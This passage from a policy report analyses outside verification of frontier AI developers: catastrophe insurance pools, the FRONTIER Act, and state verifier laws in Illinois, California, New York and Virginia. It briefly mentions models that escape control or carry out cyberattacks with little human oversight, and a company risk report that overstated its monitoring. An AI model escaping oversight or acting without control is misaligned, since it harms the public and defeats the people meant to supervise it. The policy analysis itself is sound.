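Supporters of compulsory insurance argue that it could extend testing to catastrophic risks. A developer can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost many times more. Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they jointly own. An insurer owned by only one developer would not qualify. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), also by Trout, adds that insurers would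 have to pool their money to cover such large risks. The insurers could then share the cost of safety research instead of each waiting for a competitor to pay for it.

American nuclear power works partly this way. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government provides a backstop. In the earlier example, an insurer liable for $500 million would save $250,000 from the evaluation, which is still less than the evaluation would cost. An industry pool that paid the other $9.5 billion would save $4.75 million and have a strong reason to order the evaluation.

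After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators created an organisation to inspect one another's plants. They also created a jointly owned insurer that gave discounts to safer plants. Serious incidents then fell sharply, though regulators also tightened their rules after the accident.

A pool for AI would have far fewer members. If five developers shared a $10 billion loss equally, each would owe $2 billion. No pool could cover a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which Trout and colleagues estimate caused over $10 trillion in health-related losses in the United States alone.

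Part of such a loss could be paid only by a government, but government backing might make developers less careful. Trout and colleagues say there is evidence that the US backstop for terrorism insurance has had this effect. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that a government agency would find it expensive to estimate the risk and would know much less about it than the developers it insured. Compulsory cover could also encourage insurers to compete by asking developers few questions, since developers would need only the cheapest policy that satisfied the law. Even Trout thinks a broad requirement with low coverage limits would be the wrong approach.

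Government backing would probably extend testing only if developers had to pass outside evaluations to get it and paid more when the results were poor. A government prepared to impose those conditions could require the evaluations by law instead. Adding an insurer would give someone other than the developer a financial reason to make sure the evaluations were careful, but only if the insurer kept a large enough share of the loss.

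## United States bills to license private AI verifiers

Several American bills would have the government license private organisations to evaluate AI developers. The idea comes from "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed in 2019. Under their proposal, the government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so the regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government checks the results and revokes the licences of regulators that fail.

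For example, a government might limit how often a model helps someone make a biological weapon. One verifier might hire experts to attack the model, and another might monitor how customers use it. Either method would be acceptable if the approved models stayed within the limit. An EU notified body has less freedom, because it checks products against requirements the EU has written.

The main American supporter of this approach is Fathom, a non-profit funded by philanthropists that takes no corporate donations. Under the model in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets safety standards and licensed "independent verification organisations" compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Developers who opt in get a trusted signal for customers and more legal certainty. Some of the 2026 bills would instead make verification compulsory, and some would give developers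 no legal benefit for it.

### The federal proposals

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They sought comments on the 269-page text before formally introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft would require verifiers to be licensed (Digital Policy Alert, *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation*, 2026). It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

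The draft soon met opposition, largely because it would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported objections from labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI.

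On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with five co-sponsors including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It takes its audits and transparency reports from the June draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

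### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts the heavier duties on two groups of these developers, defined by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI.

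Every large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows that framework. The auditor doesn't need a licence. The audit doesn't assess whether the framework is adequate, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily.

Very large developers must also hire a licensed verifier, which judges whether the framework and the company's actual safeguards are good enough. The verifier reports at least every six months, and its review includes models the company uses only internally. It can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its report must describe any important limits on what it saw. These terms are stronger than those of most of OpenAI's embedded evaluators.

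The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report within 30 days of receiving it. If federal or participating state officials think the developer has redacted too much, they can ask the Commerce Department to review the redactions.

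The bill does not directly require a developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations. A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to respond to them, but responding with an inadequate plan is not itself an offence. The department's rules could close this gap, because they must cover when corrective action is mandatory. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, and a developer that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day.

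The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a vague standard. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model provides $20 billion in benefits a year but might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. A verifier that puts the chance of disaster at 1% a year would expect $10 billion of harm and approve the safeguards, while one that puts it at 3% would expect $30 billion and reject them. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk for an event that has never happened, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree. The test would also allow a very dangerous model if its expected benefits were large enough.

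### State laws

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require annual outside audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law starts to take effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

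The Illinois law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Auditors check companies against the companies' own frameworks, as in the FRONTIER Act's annual audits (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

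OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private companies would have to make highly subjective judgements about safety without clear national standards (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*). The objection applies more to the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks than to an audit of whether a company kept its promises.

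California has chosen a voluntary system in which companies can decide whether to hire a verifier. On September 9 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, whose sponsors had agreed in June to make the two bills work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set out how it will select and supervise independent verification organisations. A verifier can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

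SB 813 gives verifiers no right of access and doesn't require anyone to publish an assessment. Each verifier must report annually on its methods and on changes to its funding, which will help people judge the verifier but not the AI systems it has checked.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. Under the 2025 version, auditors had to enrol and pay a fee before doing any audit that state law required, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. An earlier version also had rules for auditors who had worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months, and protected whistleblowers at audit firms (LegiList, *AB 1405*).

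In New York, *A. 11636* (New York State Assembly, 2026) would require large frontier developers to hire a verifier every year. Its sponsors introduced it on July 29, and it went to the Assembly's science and technology committee. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier that has no financial stake in them, and after that they would have to choose a state-accredited one.

The New York bill has two useful features that the others lack. The verifier would publish the summary itself, so the developer would not control the wording. The verifier would also have to report whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with its findings. That requirement could have exposed the problem METR noticed at Anthropic, where the public risk report made the company's monitoring look stronger than the withheld evidence suggested.

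Virginia also enacted a bill in April to create a framework for independent verification organisations, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026). Its summary refers to standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, a much broader aim than preventing catastrophes.

| | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | California SB 813 | New York A. 11636 | Illinois law |
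|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced in July | Introduced in July | Signed in September | Sent to committee in July | Signed in July; audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Large developers | Very large developers | Any company that volunteers | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Who approves the evaluator | Nobody | Commerce Department | Government Operations Agency | A state office, from 2029 | — |
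| Who chooses and pays | Developer | Developer chooses; rules on funding to follow | Assessed company may do both | Developer | Developer hires |
| Access | Necessary records, staff and systems | The same, with ongoing monitoring | Whatever the parties agree | Unredacted documents and other necessary material | — |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Verifier's methods, not its findings | Verifier's own summary | Summary |
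| Conflict rules | No financial interest; fee can't depend on result | Independence from the AI industry | No operational dependence; fee can't depend on result | No financial stake; fee can't depend on result | No financial interest |
| After a bad finding | Fines possible for breaking the framework | Plan to fix problems; suspension if danger is imminent | Nothing automatic | Fines possible for breaking the framework | — |

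### Expertise and speed

Fathom argues that government can't keep up with AI and that companies can't be trusted to evaluate their own work. Private verifiers can offer higher salaries than a government agency and can change a test without waiting for new legislation. To make use of this flexibility, the FRONTIER Act requires licence applicants to explain how their methods will keep pace with new technology, and requires the government to revoke a licence if the methods become obsolete.

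A system of licensed verifiers is slow to set up. California's agency has until 2028 just to publish its criteria. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department has 180 days to write its rules, and very large developers then have at least a year to hire a verifier after the department licenses the first available one. If the department took all 180 days and then licensed a verifier immediately, the first developers would have to hire one about 18 months after the bill became law, by which time several generations of models could have appeared.

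Private organisations may also lack reliable methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) agrees that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But it warns that tests often fail to measure what assessors intend, that people use AI in ways that are hard to predict, and that experts disagree about the main risks. A licence shows that the government considers a verifier competent, but the verifier still can't run a valid test if none exists.

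An effective system also needs the right scope. The Center for Democracy and Technology says New York City's hiring law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The same concern applies to the frontier bills, because a thorough audit of weapons risks does not assess how a model treats job applicants.

### The risk of lenient verifiers

Under all of these proposals, the company being checked would choose its verifier, as bond issuers choose their rating agencies. Even with a ban on paying for a particular result, the verifier would have an incentive to please the company to win its next contract. Developers could also study verifiers' published methods and pick the verifier whose tests their models would most easily pass.

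The FRONTIER Act has some protection against this. The verifier must send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hide a bad assessment and commission another. The department must also revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix.

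That incentive will be weak if mistakes are rarely discovered. In the earlier example, an evaluator with $10 million of future profit at stake had an expected loss of less than $10,000 from approving a harmful system. If the department had a second verifier repeat one in five assessments, and every repeat exposed a wrongful approval, the expected loss would rise to about $2 million. The bill lets the department order extra assessments to reproduce or validate earlier findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But it doesn't require them, so their value would depend on whether the department ordered any.

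The department could go further and assign verifiers itself, as Gujarat does with auditors. None of the texts in the table provides for this.

### Legal protection for developers and verifiers

Under an early version of SB 813, if a certified model caused injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise, according to CalMatters' record of the bill's versions, *SB 813* (2026). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's official source.

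This protection could have created demand for lenient certificates. Suppose a developer expects to pay $20 million in damages, and the presumption would halve that. A certificate would then be worth $10 million to it even if the verifier had checked very little. The developer would do best to choose the cheapest and least demanding approved verifier.

California later removed the presumption. Under the signed law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle the case. This is fairer to victims, who can argue that the audit was superficial. It also gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit, especially if they expect a bad result, which could help the people suing them.

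The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers instead of developers. People could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed only if the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A careless verifier would not be liable, whereas French courts could consider whether the certifier in the PIP breast implant case had been negligent.

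There is a reasonable argument for some immunity. A small organisation could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and few would accept the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But a limit on damages would have addressed this while still making careless verifiers pay something. Under the bill, the threat of losing its licence is almost the only incentive a verifier has to be careful.

### A shortage of verifiers

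The FRONTIER Act requires applicants to demonstrate independence from the AI industry, which could disqualify many of the organisations with relevant experience. Accenture, for example, sells products based on Anthropic's Claude. METR has no such commercial role, but its investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigation also relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. The Commerce Department would have to decide whether free computing compromises an evaluator's independence and, if it does, who else should pay for it.

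The duty to hire a verifier begins only after the department licenses one with capacity for the work. If no organisation qualifies, very large developers would undergo only the annual compliance audit. If just one qualifies, they would all have to hire it a year later, and the department might feel pressure to license weaker applicants to avoid this.

The bill lets verifiers subcontract to specialists, so a large audit firm could manage an assessment and pay a small laboratory to test for biological risks. This would make better use of scarce experts, though they would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the verifiers. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed verifiers, so any shortage would at least show up early.

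### What the bills leave uncovered

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company is a large developer only if it has both high revenue and high spending. A startup that had spent $5 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would not need an audit or a licensed verifier, even if it had built one of the world's most capable models. It would still have to report serious safety incidents. The exemption is a serious gap because a company that keeps its model for internal use may have little revenue, and outsiders have no product to test.

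The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk, with no expiry date. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years could need an audit under Illinois law but not under the federal bill, so if the bill passed, neither requirement would apply to it. The federal bill would, however, cover some companies that Illinois law doesn't. California's voluntary system would probably survive because it imposes no duties on developers.

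The compulsory schemes mostly don't cover companies that build products on other developers' models. A business could give another developer's model access to customers' bank accounts without an outside test of the resulting agent. California's verifiers could assess such a product, but only if somebody chose to hire them. The federal bill still leaves states free to regulate how businesses use AI and to protect children from it.

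The FRONTIER Act would cover open-weight models. A developer that releases the weights of an existing model would have to publish a report on the release if it calls for a new risk assessment. But someone who downloads the model and removes its safeguards would usually be too small to need an audit. An emergency order could restrict the original developer and those working with it, but could not recall copies that others had already downloaded. The bill would also be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer with no American offices or assets.

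The compulsory audits would mostly not cover ordinary harms. Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk is catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out with little human oversight, or a model that escapes control. This definition excludes a chatbot that contributed to 1,000 separate suicides. It also excludes discrimination, loss of privacy, pollution from data centres and poor working conditions for data labellers, however many people they affected.

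MLex (2026) expects other states to follow California in 2027. If those states also adopt voluntary systems, they may increase the supply of approved evaluators without giving developers much reason to hire them.
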